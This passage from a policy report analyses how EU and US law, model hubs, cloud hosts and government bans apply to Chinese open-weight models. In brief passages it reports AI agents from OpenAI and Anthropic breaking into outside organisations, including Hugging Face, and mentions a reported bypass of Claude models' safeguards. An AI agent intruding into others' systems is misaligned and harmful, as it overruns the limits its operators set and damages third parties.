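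| Duty | Who owes it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation and unfair social scoring | System providers and deployers | Already in force |
| Avoid systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | System providers and deployers | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | System providers | Since 2 August 2026 |
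| Put machine-readable marks on generated content | System providers | Since 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market |
| Label deepfakes, and disclose emotion recognition and some AI-written public-interest text | Deployers | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Meet the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | System providers and deployers | From 2 December 2027 |
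| Meet the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | System providers and deployers | From 2 August 2028 |

Summarising claims for staff is probably not a high-risk use. Using the same model to price life or health policies for individual customers would be high-risk, because the Act lists that use. From December 2027, an insurer that did this would have to manage the tool's risks, document how it works, show that it is accurate and secure enough, keep logs and arrange for human oversight. A company that only bought the tool would have fewer duties, chiefly to follow the instructions, supervise the tool's use and monitor its performance. But a company that put a general chatbot to a high-risk use would itself become the provider of a high-risk system.

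These duties come closest to an affirmative safety requirement on a company within the EU's reach, but the insurer's evidence covers only one use. Testing whether Qwen prices policies fairly reveals almost nothing about whether it could help someone write malicious software.

The insurer may also struggle to get information from Alibaba. The Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and technical help they will give. It exempts suppliers of many open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A company that downloads a model from a hub usually signs no agreement, so it has nothing to enforce and must rely on its own tests.

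National authorities enforce the rules for most systems, while the AI Office handles those whose provider also made the underlying model. The AI Office therefore oversees DeepSeek's own chatbot, and an Italian authority oversees the insurer's tool. National enforcement started slowly. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their single contact point was, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

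### Enforcement against model providers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from model providers, obtain access to their models for testing, and require them to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses safety practices with the provider, and to use the formal powers if these discussions are not enough.

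A developer can make these discussions easier by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for meeting the model duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, while xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer was on the list. Declining to sign is not a breach, but the company must then show in some other way that it complies, and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

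Chinese model developers also did not sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) found that Lenovo was the only Chinese company named among about 190 signatories. It suggests that if the developers signed to win European business, Beijing might restrict the export of their most advanced weights. This is speculation about motive, but it would help explain why companies with a growing European market have not taken the easier route to compliance.

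As far as public reports show, no Chinese developer has appointed a representative under the Act or notified the Commission of a systemic-risk model. This is weak evidence that none has, because a developer could do either without announcing it. Providers of many well-known models also have until 2 August 2027 to comply, because they placed those models on the market before 2 August 2025. These models include DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and the original Qwen3 family.

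According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. It also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their safety duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign providers in the EU and so has an interest in the matter, reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have appointed a representative by now. The published part of the account does not name the recipients.

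The known recipients of such requests are American. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organisations during the summer. The Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. A Commission spokesperson had already warned on 11 September that the EU could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). There is no public record of a fine, a recall or a formal information request involving a Chinese developer under the Act.

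Staffing may be part of the reason. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, including DeepSeek. By October the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A small office would reasonably start with American companies that were likely to reply and whose agents had just caused serious incidents.

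### Whether anyone in the EU holds the model-level duties

The most serious objection to this arrangement is that, for many foreign models, nobody in the EU is responsible for the model itself. The provider is the developer, which is abroad and, under the open-source exemption, does not have to appoint a representative in the EU. The companies that integrate or fine-tune the model almost never become providers.

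The objection is correct for models below the systemic-risk threshold, but it matters less than it seems. Alibaba's remaining duties for a typical Qwen model are to have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. If it ignores them, European authors lose one way to find out whether Alibaba used their work, and the insurer learns less about the model it is running. But nobody loses a safety assessment, because a French developer releasing the same model under the same licence would not owe one either.

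The gap is much more serious for systemic-risk models. The Act requires their developers to test them, reduce risks and report incidents, and a developer that ignores the EU does none of this. European companies may still build on its model, and they do not take on the duties the developer has breached. In other areas, EU law requires importers to check that the foreign manufacturer has done its safety work. The AI Act puts duties on importers and distributors of high-risk systems, as Marcelin (2026) notes for the European Parliament's research service, but has no equivalent for models.

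Making integrators responsible whenever the developer failed to comply would formally close the gap, but for most integrators it would amount to a ban on using the model commercially, because they could supply only their own tests and not the developer's records. It would also not affect private individuals who download the weights, since the Act's deployer duties do not cover purely personal use.

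The size of the gap also depends on the developer. Alibaba has European business to protect. It sells cloud services in Europe, and Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Qwen into its product-management software. A fine of 3 percent of Alibaba's turnover could run to billions of euros. DeepSeek is harder to enforce rules against, as the Italian privacy order showed. The AI Office could designate one of its models as a systemic risk and order the company to withdraw it, but DeepSeek could ignore that order too.

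The AI Office does not need a developer's cooperation to examine an open-weight model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that the Commission's Joint Research Centre is already running Chinese models on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also testing a couple. An official said that safety and security are not the main focus of the research centre's study. But tests of this kind could give the AI Office grounds to designate a model, and give European companies a warning about it, even if the developer never responded.

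## American AI safety laws and models trained abroad

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so the binding safety rules for advanced models come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the Act close to California's law. The RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws target developers of very large models and exclude almost every company that only runs or fine-tunes someone else's model.

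### Whom the state laws bind

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) and New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) share their main definitions. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

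| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
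| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Large frontier developers | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Under California's SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, autonomous crime or loss of control. A large developer has to assess that risk, but it can release the model without anyone's approval. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the law "very light-touch". Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit of whether the developer complies, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois law has the same compute and revenue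 thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The definitions do not exclude foreign developers. Uploading weights counts as "deploying" a model, because the term covers making it available to others for use, modification or copying. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and a Chinese model on a server in Manhattan would meet that condition.

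The compute threshold excludes far more Chinese models than geography does. Alibaba would have had to train Qwen3-32B on about 520 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, more than fourteen times as many as it used. Training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly a thirtieth of the threshold compute. Larger Chinese models may cross it in time, and Alibaba would easily meet the revenue test. A smaller laboratory might not meet that test, and would then have to provide only the basic facts and the incident reports. Neither law sets a civil penalty for a small developer that fails to provide them. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the handful of companies that RAISE affects in practice.

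### How the laws count fine-tuning

Both statutes count the original training run towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, along with any later fine-tuning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls this cumulative compute. This rule prevents a developer from staying under the threshold by splitting its training into stages, but it is harder to apply when two companies do the training.

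Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and an American company fine-tunes it with another 10^21. The altered copy is a frontier model because the total is above the threshold. The American company is probably not a frontier developer, because that definition depends on how much computing "the person has used, or intends to use". A regulator could argue that the definition of a developer refers back to the clause that adds the computing for original training and fine-tuning together. Under that reading, anyone who fine-tuned such a model on a single machine would become a frontier developer, which fits badly with the California legislature's stated wish to spare smaller companies behind the frontier.

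The wording also allows a frontier model to have no frontier developer. If the Chinese company used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and the American one added 2 × 10^25 by fine-tuning it, the model would cross the threshold even though neither company had crossed it alone. Few companies could afford that much fine-tuning today, but this is the case in which the American company would have changed the model most.

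California's legislature passed a rule for fine-tuners in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an earlier California State Assembly analysis. New York's original bill covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The final version dropped them when it adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

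These laws therefore do not require an American company that runs Kimi or Qwen to test the model for catastrophic risk or to report a serious incident. The company can report one voluntarily, since both states accept reports from the public. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* also concludes that RAISE does not regulate deployers as a class. However, one loosely drafted clause allows New York to fine "any person" $1,000 a day for operating a "large frontier model" without a disclosure statement. The Act does not define "large frontier model" and requires the statement only from large frontier developers, so a company running someone else's model should not face the fine.

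Both gaps may narrow. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The legislature also conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the leading ones, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law that does, but no such law had passed by early December 2026. In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed suspending state laws on model development for three years while leaving laws on use in place, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September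 on a bill that would override state AI laws, give developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe releases.

The White House also wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but preserve their general laws on fraud and consumer protection (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). This would greatly affect OpenAI but have little effect on an American company using Chinese weights, because most of the laws that apply to that company would remain in force.

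### What general law asks of the deployer

SB 53 and RAISE add to a company's existing legal duties without replacing any. A company using foreign weights has almost no duties beyond these existing ones.

Negligence law requires companies to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to others. A court would ask whether the company tested the model for the job, limited what it could do unsupervised, and responded to known faults. Open weights make it harder to blame the developer, because the company running the model chooses the safeguards. But the injured person must prove that carelessness caused the harm, which is difficult when a criminal misused the model to cause it, and negligence claims between strangers usually fail if the only loss is financial.

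Product liability can apply even to a careful seller if its product is defective. A company that sells an app built on Qwen is the app's manufacturer, so a customer harmed by the app can sue that company without having to sue Alibaba. A host that passes the model on unchanged looks more like a retailer. Many states protect retailers from these claims, but some withdraw that protection when the manufacturer is beyond the court's reach, as a Chinese laboratory with no American assets may well be.

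Courts have not yet settled when software counts as a product. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Florida has sued OpenAI over an allegedly "defective product", and that courts have been declining to give chatbots the immunity that websites enjoy for what their users post. A company that uses a model only internally sells no product, so negligence matters more to it than product liability.

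Consumer-protection law forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. A company generally does not have to disclose that its model was originally developed in China, but it may not lie about that or about where customers' data goes if the answer would matter to them. California is now testing how far such laws extend. On 16 November 2026, it sued OpenAI over the July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53.

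In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that California wants court-ordered changes and any profits from the risky practices, while OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. OpenAI is a developer, but the suit's nuisance theory concerns running dangerous agents without adequate safeguards. If that theory succeeds, a state could try it against an American company that runs agents on Chinese weights.

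Sector rules are more specific. A lender must give a rejected applicant the actual reasons for the decision, whichever model it used. A hospital that sends patient records to a company hosting a model needs a contract requiring that company to protect them. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that discriminates in hiring, and New York City requires a bias audit before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. The audit requirement is one of the few American rules that demand evidence before use, but it covers only bias. Otherwise, enforcement mostly comes after someone has been hurt, and it does little against a hobbyist who cannot pay damages.

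### The voluntary federal framework

An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine advanced models before release, chiefly for their cyber abilities. Under the framework that followed in August, companies can submit closed models for review on agreed security terms. The White House does not plan to publish the text, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the framework explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release.

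Chinese developers have almost nothing to gain by joining the framework. A source told Axios that American companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", which matter to a company that wants federal contracts or fears regulation. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has no federal contracts to protect. If it joined, it would have to show an unreleased model to a government that is considering restrictions on its products. It loses nothing by staying out, because the framework does not restrict its published weights.

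Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, told Axios that the framework's treatment of open models could help Chinese companies. But the framework is voluntary for American companies too, so the advantage is small unless review becomes, in practice, a condition of doing business. Axios also reported that in 2025 the administration had considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That order would have placed a clear duty on domestic hosts, which the framework does not do.

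### The order against Anthropic

The government's firmest action against an AI model in 2026 was against an American one. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government was worried about a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

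Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It had regularly sent such letters to chip exporters. Bloomberg published this one on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined its legal basis. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as China and Russia, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality and identified no military use. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

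A more basic question was whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a prompt. Under the export rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil counts as an export to that person's country. But Fable users receive only answers, not the model's weights, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could argue that rivals can distil a model from enough of its answers. The *Review* finds this argument weak, because the rules on releases within the country exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a model is not an export.

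The Commerce Department had reversed the ban on Fable 5 by 1 July, when Graylin and Rosenwasser's article appeared. They wrote that the administration had extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### Whether users moved to Chinese weights

Opponents of strict domestic rules argue that such rules push users towards foreign models that the rules don't cover. The June order looks like a good test of this argument because it removed two leading American models overnight. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day under the MIT licence and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser present both releases as responses to the order and conclude that it did lasting damage to trust in American suppliers.

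Their evidence shows that competitors saw an opportunity, but not that customers switched to them. Training a large model takes much longer than a day, so the ban affected at most the timing and marketing. They also cite the Chinese share of traffic on OpenRouter, which rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. Lambert and Brand's January figures show that much of that rise came before June.

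A proper test would compare weekly use before the ban, during it and after Fable returned. Even then, the effect of the ban would be hard to isolate. GLM-5.2 arrived at the same time and was far cheaper than Fable, so some customers would have switched to it without any ban.

The argument is still plausible for rules that make a model unavailable or much more expensive. Good substitutes exist. DoorDash said it could quickly stop using most of its Chinese models, and companies can probably switch to Chinese models just as quickly. A business that lost Fable without warning had good reason to keep a downloaded model as a backup.

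But safety rules need not work that way. Commerce cut off a service people were already using, without notice, whereas a test before release delays a product nobody depends on yet. SB 53 requires less than such a test. Its largest fine, $1 million, is trivial for the large companies it targets, and publishing a risk plan gives their customers no obvious reason to leave. The objection would be much stronger if mandatory testing added months of delay.

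Graylin and Rosenwasser also reply that Chinese companies face rules at home. Public AI services there must pass a security assessment and register before launch, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. China does regulate AI, but these rules govern services offered to the public in China. They don't cover a copy of the weights running in Ohio, so they offer American users little reassurance.

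Rules on how AI is used are much harder to escape by switching models. An employer in Chicago has the same duty not to discriminate against job applicants whether its hiring tool runs on Claude or Qwen.

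## Model hubs and cloud hosts

A developer that ignores foreign regulators still depends on other companies to reach most of its users. A model hub such as Hugging Face distributes the weights and usually doesn't know what people do with them. A cloud host runs the model, so it can filter prompts and outputs, close a customer's account, or stop running the model. Some companies do both. Hugging Face also rents out servers on which customers can run models from its hub.

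### What the law asks of a hub

Most of the rules that apply to hubs were designed for websites full of other people's posts.

| Law | What a hub must do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | Examine notices of illegal content promptly, tell the sender what it decided, and give the uploader reasons for any removal | The hub has no general duty to look for illegal content |
| EU AI Act | Nothing, for a model it only stores | The duties fall on the model's provider |
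| US Section 230 | Nothing; the law blocks most civil claims that treat a website as the publisher of its users' uploads | It doesn't block federal criminal charges or copyright claims |
| US Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Remove material promptly after a valid complaint, or risk liability for damages | It concerns only copyright |
| US Take It Down Act | Remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | It covers the images, but not the models that produce them |

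The DSA also requires all but the smallest platforms to let uploaders appeal, and fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Hugging Face is an American company with a large office in Paris, so European authorities can enforce these duties against it far more easily than against DeepSeek.

It is much less clear when a set of weights counts as illegal content. No EU law forbids sharing Kimi or Qwen. The best argument for removing such a model would be that its developer had skipped the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models, which made offering it in the EU unlawful. But a hub can't tell from a download page whether Moonshot has notified the Commission or tested its model properly, so a notice making this argument would rarely give the hub the clear knowledge that ends its protection from liability.

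A formal decision, by contrast, would make the illegality fairly plain. If the AI Office ordered DeepSeek to withdraw a model and DeepSeek did not comply, someone could send the order to Hugging Face with a notice, and Hugging Face would risk liability by leaving the model up. As far as public reports show, no authority has tried this, but it would give the AI Office a way to act against a developer with no European assets.

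If the victim of a cyberattack sued Hugging Face in the United States over a model the attacker had downloaded from it, Hugging Face would probably invoke Section 230 and argue that the weights were information supplied by somebody else. Courts have not settled whether that argument works for a file that is dangerous because of what it can do, and the victim could argue that the model is a defective product. A cloud host that runs the model has a weaker defence, because its own machines produce the harmful answer.

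### What Hugging Face removes, and what happens to the copies

Hugging Face's own rules give it much more freedom to remove a model than the law gives a regulator to demand its removal. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) allow it to take down content "at any time, at our sole discretion" if it has a concern. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a commentary from a service that tracks platform rules, adds that the company can restrict models case by case, even when they don't clearly fall into a forbidden category. Hugging Face could therefore remove a Chinese model on safety grounds without waiting for a legal ruling, but it has a commercial reason not to, since Chinese models account for about two fifths of its downloads.

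Hugging Face's partner Protect AI scans models for malicious code and shows users the results before they download, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator. The scans protect the downloader's computer, but they don't test whether the model would help someone attack other people's computers.

Hugging Face has removed models for other reasons, though not consistently. It took down several that produced audio of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. A co-founder removed one, citing the hub's rule against impersonation and a ban on political uses in the terms of some underlying software. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the hub hosted dozens of models for making pornographic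 images of female celebrities, in breach of its content policy.

Copies of a model tend to survive its removal from a hub. Civitai, a site for image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai announced the ban in advance, and that its users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models and moved a large collection of them to Hugging Face.

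In April 2024 a Microsoft team published the language model WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, then pulled it within about a day because the team had overlooked a toxicity test that Microsoft required before release. People who had already copied the weights uploaded them to Hugging Face again, and hosts kept selling access to the model.

No public case shows what would happen if Hugging Face removed a leading Chinese model. Chinese developers also commonly post their weights on ModelScope, a hub that Alibaba runs from China, where Hugging Face is blocked. ModelScope would probably keep its copy unless Beijing objected. Removal would still matter to casual users, because much of the standard software downloads models from Hugging Face by default. A company that had built a product on the model would only need to change the address from which its software downloads the weights.

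### What the large clouds say they checked

When Microsoft added DeepSeek-R1 to its Azure cloud in January 2025, its *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* said that the model had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Five weeks later, Microsoft's *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* (2025) promised security investigations only for "key" models and advised customers to judge any model as they would third-party software.

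Microsoft now divides its catalogue into two classes. According to its *Safety evaluations transparency note*, the company has evaluated the models it sells directly, while all others "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". The unevaluated class includes open models that come through Hugging Face or Fireworks AI, an American host. It also includes Anthropic's Claude, so the classification does not indicate special suspicion of Chinese models. Anthropic publishes long reports on its own safety tests, but a customer who picks an obscure model from the same class may find no safety test results.

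*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article that argues for restrictions on Chinese models, classes all Chinese open-weight models as unevaluated. That is too broad, because Microsoft sells several directly, including a later version of DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. But Microsoft's evaluation of K2.6 is of limited use to customers, who can't see much of it. The safety evaluations entry on Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *Kimi-K2.6*, reads "The provider has not supplied this information." Microsoft does warn on the page that the model is unusually likely to reproduce protected material, such as song lyrics, which suggests that it ran at least some tests of its own.

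The newer and more capable Kimi K3 reached Azure customers in July 2026 through Fireworks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Microsoft handles the billing and user accounts, while Fireworks runs the model. K3 is therefore one of the models Microsoft has not evaluated, even though customers buy it through Microsoft's platform.

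Microsoft puts a filter on many of the language models it hosts. The categories Microsoft lists for the filter include hate, self-harm, sexual and violent content, so it might well miss a request for working malicious code. Customers can switch the filter off, and some ways of connecting to a model bypass it unless the customer adds it separately.

Amazon has made no comparable claim to have tested a Chinese model. *DeepSeek-R1 is available fully-managed in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), an announcement from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, "highly" recommended that customers add Amazon's filtering tools to the model. AWS's *DeepSeek-V3.1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock* told customers to check for bias and monitor the results themselves. In February 2026 AWS added six more models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and MiniMax, and its *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open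 weights models* (2026) promoted their performance and low cost.

Amazon also uses its terms to distance itself from the models. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* states that Amazon sells access to Qwen, but classifies the models as "Third-Party Content" and passes on Alibaba's licences. By contrast, Anthropic sells Claude on the same service. If Qwen harmed a customer, an American court could give more weight to Amazon's role as seller than to the "Third-Party Content" label.

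Google also offers Chinese models, and Just Security found no public claim by Google or Amazon to have tested one. Google promises to defend customers against certain legal claims over AI, but the only foundation models listed in Google Cloud's *Generative AI Indemnified Services* are Google's own. That promise concerns legal costs and isn't evidence of whether a model is safe.

Any of these companies may run more tests than it publishes, since a scandal over a model it sells would damage its reputation. But customers and regulators cannot rely on tests whose methods and results they have not seen.

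### Kimi K3's licence

Until 2026, an American host could usually sell access to a Chinese model without dealing with the developer. Moonshot changed that with Kimi K3, whose weights it published on 27 July 2026. According to the licence text quoted by Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a company that sells access to models ("Model as a Service") must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 or a derivative commercially. The requirement applies if the company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months.

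The licence for the earlier Kimi K2 was far looser. It required companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name in their product. K3's revenue threshold is one-twelfth of that, and companies above it must negotiate terms instead of displaying the model's name. All of a company's revenue counts towards the threshold, including revenue from other models. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the figure "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

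The clause exempts internal use and products that embed the model in a particular feature, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*. A company like Airbnb could therefore run K3 for its own support work without paying Moonshot. If it bought access from a large host instead, part of its payment might go to Moonshot in Beijing.

Moonshot has been asking for up to 30 percent of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. The talks were at an early stage in late August, and the three cloud companies declined to comment. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller platforms. Alibaba is seeking such deals for its new model, so K3's licence may be the start of a wider change.

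One of the main attractions of a domestic host is that the developer has no control over the service. This kind of agreement weakens that advantage, because Moonshot could enforce the contract and perhaps end it. Moonshot would also want to verify what it was owed, and Reuters lists data access and the auditing of token counts among the unresolved issues. An audit can count tokens without revealing anyone's prompts, but customers would have to trust that the contract limited the audit to that, and Just Security points out that they might never see the terms.

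The tie could also help regulators, because a developer that earns money from American clouds risks losing that income. A large host could demand Moonshot's safety records as a condition of the deal, though nothing in the reported list of issues suggests that any host has. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, which could make the payments unlawful.

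It is also unclear how well hosts follow the licence. On the day of the release, seven hosts were selling K3 through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own prices. They may have had agreements with Moonshot, or they may just have matched its prices. NVIDIA, which offers K3 as a trial service, lists the model's licence as "Modified MIT", a name Moonshot stopped using with K3.

### How much control a host provides

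Just Security recommends making cloud companies and makers of coding tools the main targets of new testing standards. The large hosts are a good place to start because they are few, easy to find and subject to domestic law. They have the weights and the staff to test a model properly, and they can watch for a customer who repeatedly asks for help with break-ins. One host's safeguards can protect thousands of businesses that couldn't test a model themselves. The shelved American order on host liability relied on the same reasoning.

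The largest models are also the hardest to run without a host. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a common chip for this work, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes twelve of them just to hold the model. H200s normally come in servers of eight, so a customer would need two servers, which together probably cost more than half a million dollars. Analysts told Reuters that few customers were likely to run K3 on their own equipment.

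Renting two such servers costs about $48 an hour (about $3 for each of their sixteen chips), which a small criminal group could afford. The cloud company that rents them out supplies only the machines. It knows who is paying but normally doesn't look at what the customer has installed. A rule for companies that sell access to models would therefore miss this customer. Extending the rule to everyone who rents out computers would require them to inspect a great deal of private work unrelated to AI.

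If American hosts had to test K3 or withdraw it, customers could still buy access from a host in another country or from Moonshot itself. Most businesses wouldn't, because they want a supplier they can sue and a contract that keeps their data in the United States. But the customers most willing to switch would include people whose accounts a careful host would have closed.

Smaller models can run without a host. A model with a few billion parameters runs on a good laptop, and compression lets larger ones run on a single powerful desktop. Host rules would therefore work best on the newest and largest models, and would become less effective at controlling any given level of ability as developers achieved it with smaller models.

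## Bans on government devices and in public contracts

A government can bar its staff from using a foreign model and its agencies from buying it, much as a bank decides what employees may install on their laptops. It can do this without regulating the hubs and hosts that supply the model to everyone else.

There is a good argument for limiting bans to government devices and contracts. When a ministry refuses to install DeepSeek, everyone else remains free to publish, download, host and sell the model, so the government restricts nobody's speech and closes no private market. A government ought to be able to show that a product is harmful before forbidding the public to use it, but as a customer it can turn the product down simply because it doesn't trust the supplier. Trade rules also leave room for such bans. Members of the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement must open many public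 contracts to one another's suppliers, but China, which has been negotiating to join since 2007, is not a member.

Officials also have a special reason for caution because they hold tax, medical and police records that people had to hand over. Someone who dislikes DeepSeek's privacy terms can use another chatbot, but can't choose which software the tax office uses.

Such a ban protects only the state, so it does nothing for the guests and hosts who talk to Airbnb's Qwen assistant. If it covers everything a government contractor does, including work for private customers, it starts to look like indirect regulation of the industry.

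### What the orders forbid

Most of these orders were issued in the weeks after DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025, and many cover little beyond the app. Texas banned it from government-issued devices, and ten days later New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, barred downloads of it on devices and networks that the state's technology office manages. In January 2026 Texas added Alibaba and other Chinese technology companies to its list of prohibited technologies. This measure is potentially much wider, because Alibaba makes Qwen as well as shopping apps. Texas law allows exceptions for law enforcement and information security work.

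Some South Korean ministries, including those for defence and foreign affairs, blocked access to DeepSeek from their internet-connected computers. This prevents use of the website and the API on those computers but does not affect a copy of the weights on an internal server.

Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek, because data might leak across the border. That reason doesn't apply to a copy of the model run offline, but Taiwan had already told agencies not to use Chinese-brand information technology, so agencies probably can't run an offline copy either.

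The Czech Republic treats DeepSeek's online services differently from its open models. In July 2025 its cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, issued a warning about DeepSeek's apps, websites, web services and API, and the government banned DeepSeek's products in the state administration. The warning does not apply to DeepSeek's open models if they can be inspected and run locally without contacting the company's servers, so under those terms officials could use one on a ministry server.

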